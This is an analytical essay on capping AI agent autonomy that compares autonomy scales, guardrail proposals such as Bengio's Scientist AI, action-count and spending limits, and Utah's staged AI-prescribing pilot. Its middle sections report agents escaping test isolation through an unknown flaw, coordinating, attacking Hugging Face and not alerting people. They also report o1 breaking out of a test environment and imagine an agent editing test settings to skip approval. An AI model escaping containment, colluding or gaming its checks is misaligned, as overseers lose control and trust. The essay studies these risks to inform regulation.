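Scope and reversibility therefore matter as much as autonomy, and autonomy multiplies their effect. Raja Chatila, a robotics professor interviewed in Orange's *Agent-based AI*, says that a robot that breaks a machine does local damage, while software agents that deal with other agents around the world can set off a chain reaction. He sees less risk in agents that a company trains on its own data, tests, and keeps to one task or domain. He sees "no magic solution" for an agent that goes beyond the scope its owner intended.

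This last problem is the best reason for treating the top level differently. The owner of a payment agent caps its possible losses by choosing its tools and spending limit. If the agent can write code that gets around those restrictions, the owner no longer knows how large a mistake could be. The paper's argument supports a jump in risk at the top level better than it supports a steady rise across all five.

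### Where does the top level begin?

Mitchell and colleagues describe the top level in two ways that don't quite match. In their table, a fully autonomous agent is one in which the model creates and runs new code, while in their text it does so "beyond predefined constraints". The cash-flow agent fits only the table's description, because it can't leave its isolated computer. A ban based on the table would cover many ordinary programming assistants, while one based on the text would cover only agents whose limits are missing or don't work.

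Developers also add autonomy gradually. A programming assistant might start by suggesting code for a programmer to run. The next version runs the code itself after she clicks "yes". A later one stops asking about familiar commands, and another works all night and shows her the result in the morning. None of these changes obviously turns it into a fully autonomous agent. The levels don't draw a clear line either, since a multi-step agent whose only tool is "run any command" can do almost everything a top-level agent can.

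A ban is possible even if autonomy increases gradually. Speed limits work, although cars gain speed gradually, because police can measure speed. The authors call for ways to verify that agents stay within their limits and can't override them, which suggests a more precise rule against building agents that can change or escape their own limits. That rule would still allow the cash-flow agent. Compliance would be hard to prove, because a developer would have to show that an agent has no way to escape its limits.

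OpenAI's agents showed how hard it is to keep agents within set constraints. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them, which were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, used at least one previously unknown software flaw to get out. They were designed with predefined constraints, which put them outside the ban that Mitchell and colleagues propose, but they wrote and ran code beyond those constraints.

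### Aguirre's objection to combining three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter. In *Keep the Future Human*, he objects to combining autonomy with generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and intelligence (how well it performs them), rather than to autonomy on its own. He defines AGI as a system that is high in all three, and thinks nobody should build one until its security can be guaranteed.

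Intelligence, generality and autonomy each make the others more dangerous. Intelligence helps a system find a way past an obstacle. Generality gives it more ways to try, such as attacking software or persuading a person. Autonomy lets it try them before anyone has reviewed them. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, so it can't rewrite a bank's software. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may outperform every biologist at that task, but it does nothing else and runs only when a person uses it.

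Aguirre would disagree with Mitchell and colleagues about some systems. If a hobbyist lets a weak model write and run code without limits, the agent is at Mitchell and colleagues' top level of autonomy, but it has little of the intelligence that worries Aguirre. If a company gives an exceptionally capable, general model a fixed set of powerful tools and lets it run a business for a year, the system could still be a multi-step agent, which Mitchell and colleagues would allow, but it has all three of Aguirre's properties.

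Aguirre favours what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use for their own purposes, instead of AGI. He argues in *Keep the Future Human* that tool AI could provide almost everything people want from AGI, and that giving up AGI would not compromise national security. He is more cautious about control, calling tool AI "probably, in principle" manageable, and he accepts that it could still concentrate power.

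His account helps explain why a cap would target autonomy. The leading models are already very general and very capable, and a company can't easily remove either quality from a finished model, but it can decide how much the model does alone. The drawback is that only autonomy is then under control, and a company could quickly restore it.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as keeping themselves running. They propose that companies instead build Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change it. One part would develop theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain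 the answers are.

A Scientist AI could help human researchers directly or act as a guardrail on somebody else's agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. A non-agentic model called the Predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and other controls use the forecast to help decide whether to install the patch. Bengio founded LawZero to develop the idea. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the organisation started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the formal safety case LawZero has since made for an AI that monitors other models and blocks them when necessary.

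A guardrail like this would have to track the total risk from everything the agent has done, as well as the risk of each action. Suppose it blocks any action with a 0.1% or greater chance of serious harm, and an agent takes 1,000 actions that are each just under the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one action causes serious harm is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

The Predictor must not have aims of its own, which is hard to ensure. People act on forecasts, so a model could steer events by slanting its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes consequence-invariant training, in which the model's reward does not depend on what happens after people use its answers.

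The paper tests the idea on a simple case. Suppose a quantity z starts at zero and moves up or down one step at a time. Neither direction is naturally more likely, but people react to the Predictor's forecasts, so its answers can push z one way or the other. The Predictor's bias at any point is the probability it gives to an upward step, minus one half:

b(z) = Q(up | z) − 1/2

A consequence-invariant Predictor must treat the two directions as mirror images, so its bias b must satisfy b(−z) = −b(z). If it always gave an upward step a 60% chance, it would push z towards high values. The rule forbids this, because the bias would be +0.1 at both −3 and 3, when it should have opposite signs. But a Predictor that gives an upward step a 60% chance at −3 and a 40% chance at 3 obeys the rule, and it steers z back towards zero. The paper acknowledges that the symmetry gives no protection against a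 target at its centre, which here is zero.

The requirement also applies only to the training process, so the finished model could still break the symmetry through lopsided errors. The requirement is a promising way to remove one reason for a model to manipulate people, but it doesn't guarantee that every forecast is honest or right.

Whether the Predictor remains non-agentic also depends on how people use it. If a company repeatedly asked a Scientist AI which action would best achieve some goal, and had software carry out each answer, the whole system would be an agent, just as the joinery firm's is. In the guardrail version, an agent supervised only by another AI is still highly autonomous. Bengio's proposal may make agents safer, but it keeps people in charge only if they still make some of the decisions.

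### Would agents displace tools anyway?

The debate over tools and agents dates back to at least the early 2010s, before today's agents existed. Holden Karnofsky, then known for evaluating charities, pointed out that Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, he expected even very advanced AI to work like a tool by default.

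Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs, partly for economic reasons. Under Amdahl's law, having a person in any process, not only in AI research, limits how much it can be sped up, so a rival that removes the person can work faster. Customers also tend to want results, and Branwen notes that people would rather be at their destination than receive excellent directions.

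The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. A medical trial that stops once the evidence is clear may need far fewer patients than one with a fixed number, and Branwen thinks the same advantage applies throughout AI. An agent can also choose to only answer questions, so in principle the best agent should always do at least as well as the best tool.

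*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool AI may recommend that it be made an agent. If someone asks it for the best plan and the AI is the most effective resource available, the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out.

These arguments are strong, but they don't defeat the case for autonomy caps. The claim that an agent can always match a tool assumes the agent has learned when not to act, which July's agents had not. It also compares performance without counting harm to other people. Many of the actions that help an AI learn take place inside a computation or a training run. A model can choose what data to study without permission to send money, so a cap could leave most of an agent's learning advantage in place. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, gives another reason to doubt that agents must outcompete tools. He argues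 that the world would probably have very capable AI by the time anybody could easily build an agent that thoroughly rewrites itself, so there would be less reason to want one.

Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the spread of agents, but he expects continued pressure to build them, which would make a voluntary ban hard to keep.

### When human control adds mistakes

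Branwen also argues that people can make a system worse. One example is "advanced chess", in which human players team up with chess programs. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly chose among moves that the program suggested. From about 2007, by his account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. He makes a similar claim about aviation, saying that human error causes most accidents and that it is unclear whether pilots improve safety overall. The aviation evidence is weaker, because accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved.

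Mitchell and colleagues give a counterexample. In 1980, American warning computers falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error.

The people in 1980 had independent evidence, while a chess player who second-guesses a much stronger program has nothing to add. I think a rule could be based on this difference.

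A person's approval is most useful when she knows something the agent doesn't, or when the decision depends on what people want. The joinery firm's owner is unlikely to improve the agent's arithmetic, but she may know that the timber merchant changed banks last week.

Besides delaying useful work, restricting agents faces another objection, raised in *LLMs as a planning overhang*. If planning and forecasting tools kept improving in the meantime, the first powerful agents could use them and would be more dangerous when they arrived. The essay considers speeding up agents and slowing down planning tools instead. That would mean accepting more danger now to avoid a larger jump later, which makes sense only if restrictions on agents are bound to fail.

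### What the agents of 2026 have changed

The market has moved toward agents, as Branwen predicted. NPR reports that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both programming agents, have already changed how many software engineers work. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases on their own, but by the time of Chatila's interview, agents were negotiating prices and signing contracts for procurement departments. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to stay in tool form by default, but it has not. The claim that agents which write and run code offer no clear benefit was also wrong, at least for those that work within limits.

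Events the same year confirmed the warning that agents might override their guardrails. NPR reports that after OpenAI's agents escaped, they found a way to communicate, took on different roles and passed information to later agents. One led the attack on Hugging Face and about 700 followed. Some noted that people had not approved their actions but carried on. At most six considered alerting a person, and none did. This is evidence against relying on ordinary agents to report one another, and it strengthens Bengio's case for a guardrail without goals of its own. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes the year's incidents as agents coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified.

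*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. This would worry supporters of tool AI, because it means developers can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This case shows that the tendency exists, though not that it appears in every capable system.

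Other writers object to calling the agents rogue. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts three major escapes from test environments but says the word unhelpfully compares agents to people. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, says OpenAI simply failed to restrict its agents properly. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour may end up helping the company defend itself. They want attention on the environment OpenAI designed and its managers' decisions.

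This criticism supports limits on agents, since it holds companies responsible for what they let agents do. Whether it supports a ban is less clear. If OpenAI was careless, a more careful company might be able to run similar agents safely. But Mitchell and colleagues are right that nobody should build them if even a careful company can't contain them. The July incident fits both readings. Careful staff could also have missed the flaw that the agents exploited, since nobody knew about it. But the escapes went on for months, and *Agency and Agents* (Mollick, 2026) explains that companies run such hacking tests on models without the guardrails in consumer versions.

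## Scales for grading an agent's autonomy

A rule that allows agents some autonomy has to state how much. Researchers have written many scales for this, usually with five or six levels. The same agent often gets different grades on different scales because the scales measure different things. Mitchell and colleagues' levels depend on how much of a program's behaviour the model determines. Other scales depend on what the user still does, how well the agent performs, or what a company is prepared to take responsibility for.

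### Borrowing from cars

Many of these scales derive from one that SAE International, an engineering standards body, wrote for driving automation. It runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. *Data Agents* (2026) adapts these six levels for agents that manage and analyse data. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of grading autonomy back further, to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale in the 1970s for operating undersea machines by remote control.

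The question of who is driving a car usually has one answer because a car has one job, but agents do many jobs, and scales for them differ in what they measure. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, sort several of these scales by what they grade. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted the driving scale, grade the tasks an agent can perform. Morris and colleagues grade the AI's role, and Feng, McDonald and Zhang grade the user's. As a result, "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of Morris and colleagues' scale but to the user at level 3 of Feng, McDonald and Zhang's.

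### Grading the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out their scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which argues that autonomy is a design decision. To support this claim, they imagine five versions of one agent that differ only in how much the user takes part. The user asks each version for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
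| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plans and runs the whole project |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and takes a share of the work | Edits the plan, does the rest, and takes over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck, or needs a password or a sign-off | Answers those requests |
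| L5 | Observer | Makes every decision | Reads the logs or switches the agent off |

The difference between L3 and L4 can be small. Before writing up the results, an L3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while an L4 agent might choose a bulleted format and ask the user to approve it. An L5 agent may have only a fixed set of tools, so it isn't necessarily fully autonomous in Mitchell and colleagues' sense.

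Making a capable agent stop and ask is easier than making a weak agent work well without stopping. Removing the stops from a weak agent gives it autonomy, but it may not produce a usable report. An autonomy cap only requires making capable agents stop and ask.

The paper's method for testing an agent's level fits its claim less well. In this method, called an assisted evaluation, testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help and grade it L5 if it reaches a pass mark. If it falls short, a user starts approving or rejecting its actions, then advising it, and so on until it passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level. Suppose the pass mark is 80%, and an agent with no built-in approval gate completes 70% of its tasks alone and 85% with approvals, so it gets L4. With a better model, it completes 90% alone and gets L5, although nobody has changed what it is allowed to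 do. The method works for an agent with a built-in approval gate, because that agent stalls if nobody answers, but for other agents it mostly measures ability.

The essay also proposes autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would give a third party, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or METR, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The third party would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before dealing with the agent. Each certificate would cover one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, so giving the agent access to a new database would mean renewing the certificate.

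Certificates would let outsiders check a company's description of its own agent, but a law or a customer would still have to set a maximum level of autonomy. The developer chooses which level to apply for, and nothing in the proposal stops it from applying for L5 after the next upgrade.

In arguing for certificates, "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" criticises company safety frameworks that test only whether an agent can finish a risky task alone. It points out that an L5 agent that can earn money by itself poses a similar risk to an L4 agent that can do so after one click from a user. This also exposes a limit of the levels, since a cap at L4 protects people only if users consider what they are approving.

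Other researchers have begun to use the scale. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents and records a level of autonomy for each. Its entry requirement shows how poorly the levels on the two scales match. An agent must have at least "intermediate" autonomy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the third of five levels, at which it does most tasks alone but relies on a person for critical decisions. The index equates this with L2, the collaborator level, but the description sounds closer to L3 or L4.

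### Grading what an organisation will answer for

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, object that scales modelled on driving combine what a system can do and what it may do in a single progression. The authors work for ExxonMobil companies and wrote their framework for internal reviews of AI projects. It gives each system two grades. The Autonomous Capability Level, from C1 to C5, describes the system's abilities. The Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5, describes how much accountability the organisation will assume for what the system does:

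- **A1, "hands on":** the agent performs a small task when a person calls it.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent gives advice, and people carry it out.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent carries out many steps under supervision. Each action needs approval, unless people can reverse it or have a way to limit the harm.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set the goal and the limits but don't approve individual steps, some of which may be irreversible.
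- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies, and the agent runs operations within them.

Reviewers first grade a system's capability, which sets the highest level of autonomy they can allow. A C4 system, for example, can have A4 autonomy at most. Reviewers then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable, and send the project back for redesign if even A1 is too risky.

The paper describes two systems in use, each of which the company limits to one level below its ability. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its four specialised agents are each C3, but together they can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, so reviewers graded the whole system C4. They allowed it only A3, because an unchecked repair could corrupt data used elsewhere. The second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but may only give advice, at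 A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

These are working examples of deployment overhang. They don't show how much harm the lower levels prevent, since evaluation is left to future work. The company can also raise the level as its confidence grows, as the framework intends. Two companies could give identical agents different levels without either making a mistake, because one is willing to take responsibility for more. That suits an internal review, but a regulator trying to pace AI would need a maximum level that doesn't depend on how much risk each company will accept.

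### Authority that can shrink

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) treats permission as something an agent can lose while it is working. The owner sets a ceiling on the agent's authority, and software recalculates how much authority, up to that ceiling, the current evidence supports. Suppose tests have shown that a trading agent behaves well in calm markets. If prices swing wildly, those tests no longer apply, so the software might lower the agent's spending limit or require approval for each order.

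Replacing the model can also reduce the agent's authority, so even a better model might start with less authority than the old one until somebody tests it. The agent cannot rise above the owner's ceiling, however good the evidence, so the ceiling is an autonomy cap in the full sense.

The paper grades autonomy from A0 to A4. An A0 agent only observes, and an A1 agent analyses and makes proposals. An A2 agent may take a consequential action after a person approves it. An A3 agent acts alone within set limits, and an A4 agent can also give limited authority to other agents.

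Putting delegation at the top makes some sense, because the owner then has to control agents she didn't start herself. But delegation differs in kind from what the lower levels grade. The scale has no obvious level for an agent that can start ten helpers to read market reports but can't place an order. Shajari's full description of an agent's authority avoids this problem by listing delegation separately from the autonomy level, along with spending limits, approvals and several other dimensions.

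Shajari wrote the levels for trading and does not present them as universal. The tests used a prototype with a simulated broker, so applying the scale to other work involves some guesswork.

### One coding agent on three scales

Suppose the company that makes the joinery firm's invoice software has a coding agent. An engineer tells it that invoices with two tax rates show the wrong total. Without asking anyone, the agent edits a private copy of the code, runs the tests, and repeats this until they pass. It then needs the engineer's approval before releasing the new version to customers.

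The agent is at L4 on Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scale, because the engineer has nothing to do until the end, when she approves or refuses. If the agent also asked her how to display the totals, it would be closer to L3.

Its Allowed Autonomy Level is A3 because the engineer can reverse the edits and the one step that affects customers needs approval. Zheng and colleagues use changes saved to a code repository as an example of reversible actions, in contrast to commands sent to a chemical plant. They rate the most advanced coding agents C4, so this agent may well be capable of more than it is allowed to do.

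On Shajari's scale, the agent is at A2 because it can deploy software only with approval, and the paper counts deployment as a consequential action. Editing a private copy of the code probably doesn't count as one. But if the company treated the code itself as a protected resource, letting the agent edit it freely would move the agent up to A3.

The same agent has therefore scored a 4, a 3 and a 2. Part of the gap comes from numbering, since Shajari's scale starts at zero and A2 is its third level. The rest comes from what each scale grades. The scale based on the user's role rates the agent as very autonomous because the user is absent for most of the work. The other two scales give more weight to the release, which can affect customers, than to the hours of editing before it.

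Changing the agent's permissions brings out further differences:

| What the coding agent may do | User's role | Allowed Autonomy Level | Shajari's level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suggest edits for an engineer to make | L1 | A2 | A1 |
| Edit and test freely, but release only with approval | L4 | A3 | A2 |
| Release alone, if the company can restore the old version | L4 or L5 | A3 or A4 | A3 |
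| Release alone and let subagents release too | L4 or L5 | A3 or A4 | A4 |

The third row matters most to anyone writing a cap on autonomy. A limit of A2 on Shajari's scale would still require the engineer's approval. A limit of A3 on the Allowed Autonomy scale might not, because that level lets an agent act without approval if the action can be reversed. A limit of L4 might not either, since an agent that stops only to ask for passwords could still count as L4.

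A reversible change can also have effects that can't be undone. The company can restore the old software in a minute, but that won't recall 5,000 invoices that customers have already sent out with the wrong total.

### What a single level leaves out

The levels on these scales are in order, but nobody has measured the distance between them. Suppose agents work 20 times as fast as people, and that people keep 50% of the original work time at L2, 20% at L3 and 2% at L4. By the speed-up formula used earlier for AI research, the work would go about 1.9, 4.2 and 14.5 times as fast. Moving from L2 to L3 would roughly double the speed, and moving from L3 to L4 would more than triple it. A regulator who raised a cap by one level a year would therefore speed up the work unevenly.

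Even the order of the levels is open to dispute. On the Allowed Autonomy scale, an A1 agent can perform a small task, while an A2 agent can only give advice. A2 ranks higher because advice can influence larger decisions, but someone worried about agents taking actions might reverse the two.

A single level also hides differences between tasks. Lassiter and Bent reproduce a scale from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, that separates systems needing a person's approval from those that act entirely on their own. The coding agent needs approval to release software but tests it on its own. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) gives an agent a separate level for each skill. An agent moves up only when it has shown competence at that skill and a person has authorised the change, and it moves down automatically if its work gets worse. This would suit the coding agent well, but somebody has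 to define the skills, and two skills that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can edit the test settings and run the tests might find a setting that releases the software without a person's approval.

Other frameworks add dimensions instead. *ASTELD* (2026) classifies agent platforms on six axes, only one of which covers autonomy and human control. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) keeps a single scale of autonomy for AI in science, but recommends reporting capability, reliability and risk separately. With more detail, some agents can no longer be ranked. If one agent may spend £1,000 but can't release software, and another may release software but can't spend anything, neither has more authority overall. Shajari's mathematics allows for such cases. A cap would then need a separate limit for each kind of action.

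Some scales rate an agent's ability, but a cap needs to restrict what the agent is permitted to do. This is the most serious problem for a cap. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies a six-level scale by Mirsky, on which an L2 agent can carry out well-defined tasks alone. An L3 agent must also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person. The agents in the study could send email, manage files and run commands, but *Agents of Chaos* places them at L2 because they couldn't reliably tell when to stop. A cap at L2 would therefore allow these agents but forbid a version that knew when to ask for help.

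## Defining a threshold that can be enforced

A regulator can't enforce "L3" or "A2" as written, because two honest people may grade the same agent differently. A level becomes an enforceable rule once it specifies a quantity that outsiders can observe, a numerical limit on it, a party that must stay within the limit, and a consequence for exceeding it. For a speed limit, the quantity is speed, the limit is 30 miles an hour, the party is the driver, and the consequence is a fine.

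"People must stay in control of important payments" is vague about which payments count and doesn't specify who is responsible, how to check compliance, or what the penalty is. A more enforceable rule would require a company to hold any payment above $500 that its agents request until an employee approves it, and would fine the company $5,000 for each one it lets through without approval. Bank records and approval logs would show whether the company had complied.

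The quantity is the hardest part to choose, because companies can expand whatever nobody counts.

### What to count

Unattended running time is easy to observe, since a log shows when an agent started and when a person last stepped in. But the amount of work an agent does in an hour varies. If next year's agent works twice as fast, a one-hour limit lets it do twice as much before anyone looks, so each such upgrade loosens the limit without anyone deciding to. A time limit can also be too strict. An agent that spends all night waiting for a supplier's reply would break an eight-hour limit after doing almost nothing.

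Money has clear units, and a third party, the bank, keeps the records. But a limit on payments covers only the harm that payments cause. An agent can delete a customer database or email patients' records to a stranger without spending any money. It can also sign a three-year lease that commits its user to future payments, so a spending limit should count commitments as well as transfers.

Reversibility is closer to what people care about, but whether an action is reversible is a matter of judgement and can change within hours. A bank may be able to recall a transfer after ten minutes but not the next day. A regulator could measure reversibility with a drill in which the agent changes a copy of the company's system and an inspector times how long the staff take to restore it. The regulator could then require approval for any type of change that takes more than an hour to undo. The drill would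 not cover effects outside the company, such as an email that customers have already read.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into other systems. An auditor can inspect them before the agent acts. But counting them is misleading, because fifty keys to weather data are less dangerous than one administrator's password that may open every system in the company. A rule should therefore be based on the most damaging action each credential allows. It should also account for credentials the agent finds while working, such as passwords people have emailed to one another.

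The number of agents multiplies every other quantity, so ten agents that each run for an hour do ten hours of work. The number alone is a poor measure of risk, because one agent that controls a bank account can do more harm than a hundred that sort photographs. A developer can also describe the same software as one agent with ten tasks or as ten agents.

The broadest candidate for a threshold is the number of actions an agent takes without human input. It covers payments, deletions and emails alike, and it doesn't allow a faster model more actions, because the limit doesn't depend on how long they take.

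### Osogami's limit on action sequences

Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research developed this idea into a proposal for regulation in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025). Osogami argues that training compute, which regulators had mostly relied on, is a poor guide to how dangerous an agent is. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

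Osogami accepts that training compute predicts the abilities of ordinary language models fairly well, because most of them share a basic design. But much of an agent's skill at planning comes from the computation it does while working (inference). Two agents built on the same model have the same training compute, even if one answers immediately and the other compares thousands of plans first.

Measuring inference compute instead would create new problems. It is unclear where one run ends, because an agent may save its results and reuse them later. An agent that finds a good plan through a long search can also retrain itself to produce that plan in one step, and then the same skill takes very little compute. And if many people run the same agent separately, each within the limit, the chance that one copy finds a dangerous loophole still goes up.

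Osogami would therefore regulate actions, because an agent affects the world through them. A developer first lists everything the agent may do, leaving out anything dangerous in itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. Each remaining action, such as searching the web, is acceptable on its own in normal conditions, so the remaining danger lies in combinations. Osogami judges the sequence of actions alone, whereas conventional safety methods would check the state of the environment before each action. He considers such checks impractical for catastrophic risks, because nobody can observe the whole state of the world or knows which features to watch.

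In the simplest version, agents may take T actions in a row before a person must step in, once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions has very low risk. Such evidence for sequences of 1,000 actions would justify a limit of 1,001. Osogami writes that this approach "will inevitably slow the expansion of autonomous capabilities in AI agents" and that he intends this effect.

The extra step is safe only if danger grows gradually. Let G(T) be the danger of the worst sequence of length T, on a scale where anything up to zero is acceptable. In simplified form, Osogami assumes that:

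G(T) ≤ G(T − 1) + 1

If G(1,000) is −1 or lower, then G(1,001) can't be above zero. But in practice, danger can jump. Suppose an agent finds a bank password in an email, logs in, adds a payee and transfers the whole balance. The first three actions cost the owner nothing and the fourth empties the account, so the danger wouldn't show up in tests of three-action sequences. No one can test every sequence either, because 20 possible actions can form about 10 trillion sequences of ten.

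The most practical part of the proposal is what a company would have to file before deploying an agent:

- the list of actions the agent may take on its own
- the longest sequence allowed before a person steps in, and how the company counts it
- evidence that shorter sequences are safe

A regulator would then decide whether to allow the agent. This gives the rule a number, a responsible party and a consequence, but it lets the company define what to count. Osogami suggests counting actions with outside effects, such as requests to other software, and ignoring internal reasoning. A company could still count "run this program" as one action, even if the program sends 5,000 emails. The regulator would need its own definition that counts each email.

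Osogami would limit the combined set of actions for agents that work together, but he has no solution for agents whose actions combine by chance. He suggests that an agent could track its own actions and shut itself down at the limit, though he lists whether agents will do this reliably as an open question. That safeguard seems weak after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July 2026, and a counter in the surrounding software would be safer. He relies on legal penalties against developers who cheat.

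### Why task length is not an autonomy threshold

AI evaluators often report how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it. This measures capability, not autonomy, because a model's score stays the same whether its owner approves all its actions or never checks them. A model that can do an eight-hour job may also finish it in ten minutes. Task length is a poor guide to potential harm too, since a person might need three days to write a market report but less than a minute to wire $50,000.

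A regulator who capped task length would hold back better models but leave older ones free to spend money unsupervised. Zheng and colleagues give another reason to separate capability from autonomy, warning that autonomy levels tied to particular benchmarks may become obsolete as techniques change. They recommend relying instead on behaviour and decision-making authority that people can observe from outside.

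Regulators can still use task length to help decide which agents a rule covers, while setting the limit in dollars. For example, a regulator might apply the $500 rule to every agent whose model can complete a full day's work.

### Three rules for an invoice agent

Suppose a wholesaler lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The agent may pay up to $500 at a time and $2,000 a day, and a person must approve any new payee.

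Suppose an agent can spend up to $500 per payment and $2,000 per day. If it makes forty payments of $50 in a day, each is well below the payment limit, but together they reach $2,000, so the daily limit blocks the forty-first. Without a daily limit, a malfunctioning or tricked agent could keep sending $50 until the account was empty.

The wholesaler then adds nine more agents, each with the same three rules. Together they can spend $20,000 a day while each stays within its own limit. The cap therefore has to apply to the owner, so that all the wholesaler's agents share one daily allowance of $2,000. The same is true of caps on actions or running time. A regulator should also treat companies under common control as one owner, or the wholesaler could split itself into ten companies and get ten allowances.

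The definitions matter just as much. If "a day" means a calendar day, the agents can spend $2,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $2,000 at 12:05 a.m. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents this. If "payee" means a name, a fraudster can keep a familiar supplier's name and change the account number, so the rule should apply to the account. Even with these definitions, the agents could spend $60,000 in a 30-day month, which may be more than the wholesaler can afford to lose if nobody checks the statements.

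### A threshold that loosens in stages

The wholesaler's limits stay the same until somebody changes them, but Utah is testing a limit that loosens as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI assesses acne from a questionnaire and photographs of the face, then prescribes treatment. Practising medicine normally requires a state licence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax such a rule for one company if the agency that enforces it agrees.

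The AI's authority is narrow. It can choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it may not treat severe acne, anyone under 18, or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
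| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a person | None given |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the later reviews as daily and then weekly, but the state's description matches the company's.

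To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* also requires that the AI miss no "hard stops", the conditions under which it must block a patient or refer them to a person. A company that misses a target cannot advance, however much time has passed.

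The pilot also has a responsible party and clear consequences. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), binds Nolla's parent company and its subsidiary jointly. It allows only the services in the company's proposal, and Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. The state may end the agreement at any time, and the ordinary licensing rule then applies again. The agreement also ends after 12 months unless the state extends it, which it may do up to twice, so the cap tightens if officials do nothing. But Utah can relax only its own law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether the system also needs federal approval as a medical device.

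### What should justify each step

A hundred patients provide little evidence. If doctors agree with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of not appearing among 500 patients.

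Nolla does have earlier evidence. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying that the company tested more than 10,000 cases in advance. Nolla also reported that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations in real-world cases. The company therefore believes it has already met the 95% target, so the target mainly tests whether performance drops in the pilot.

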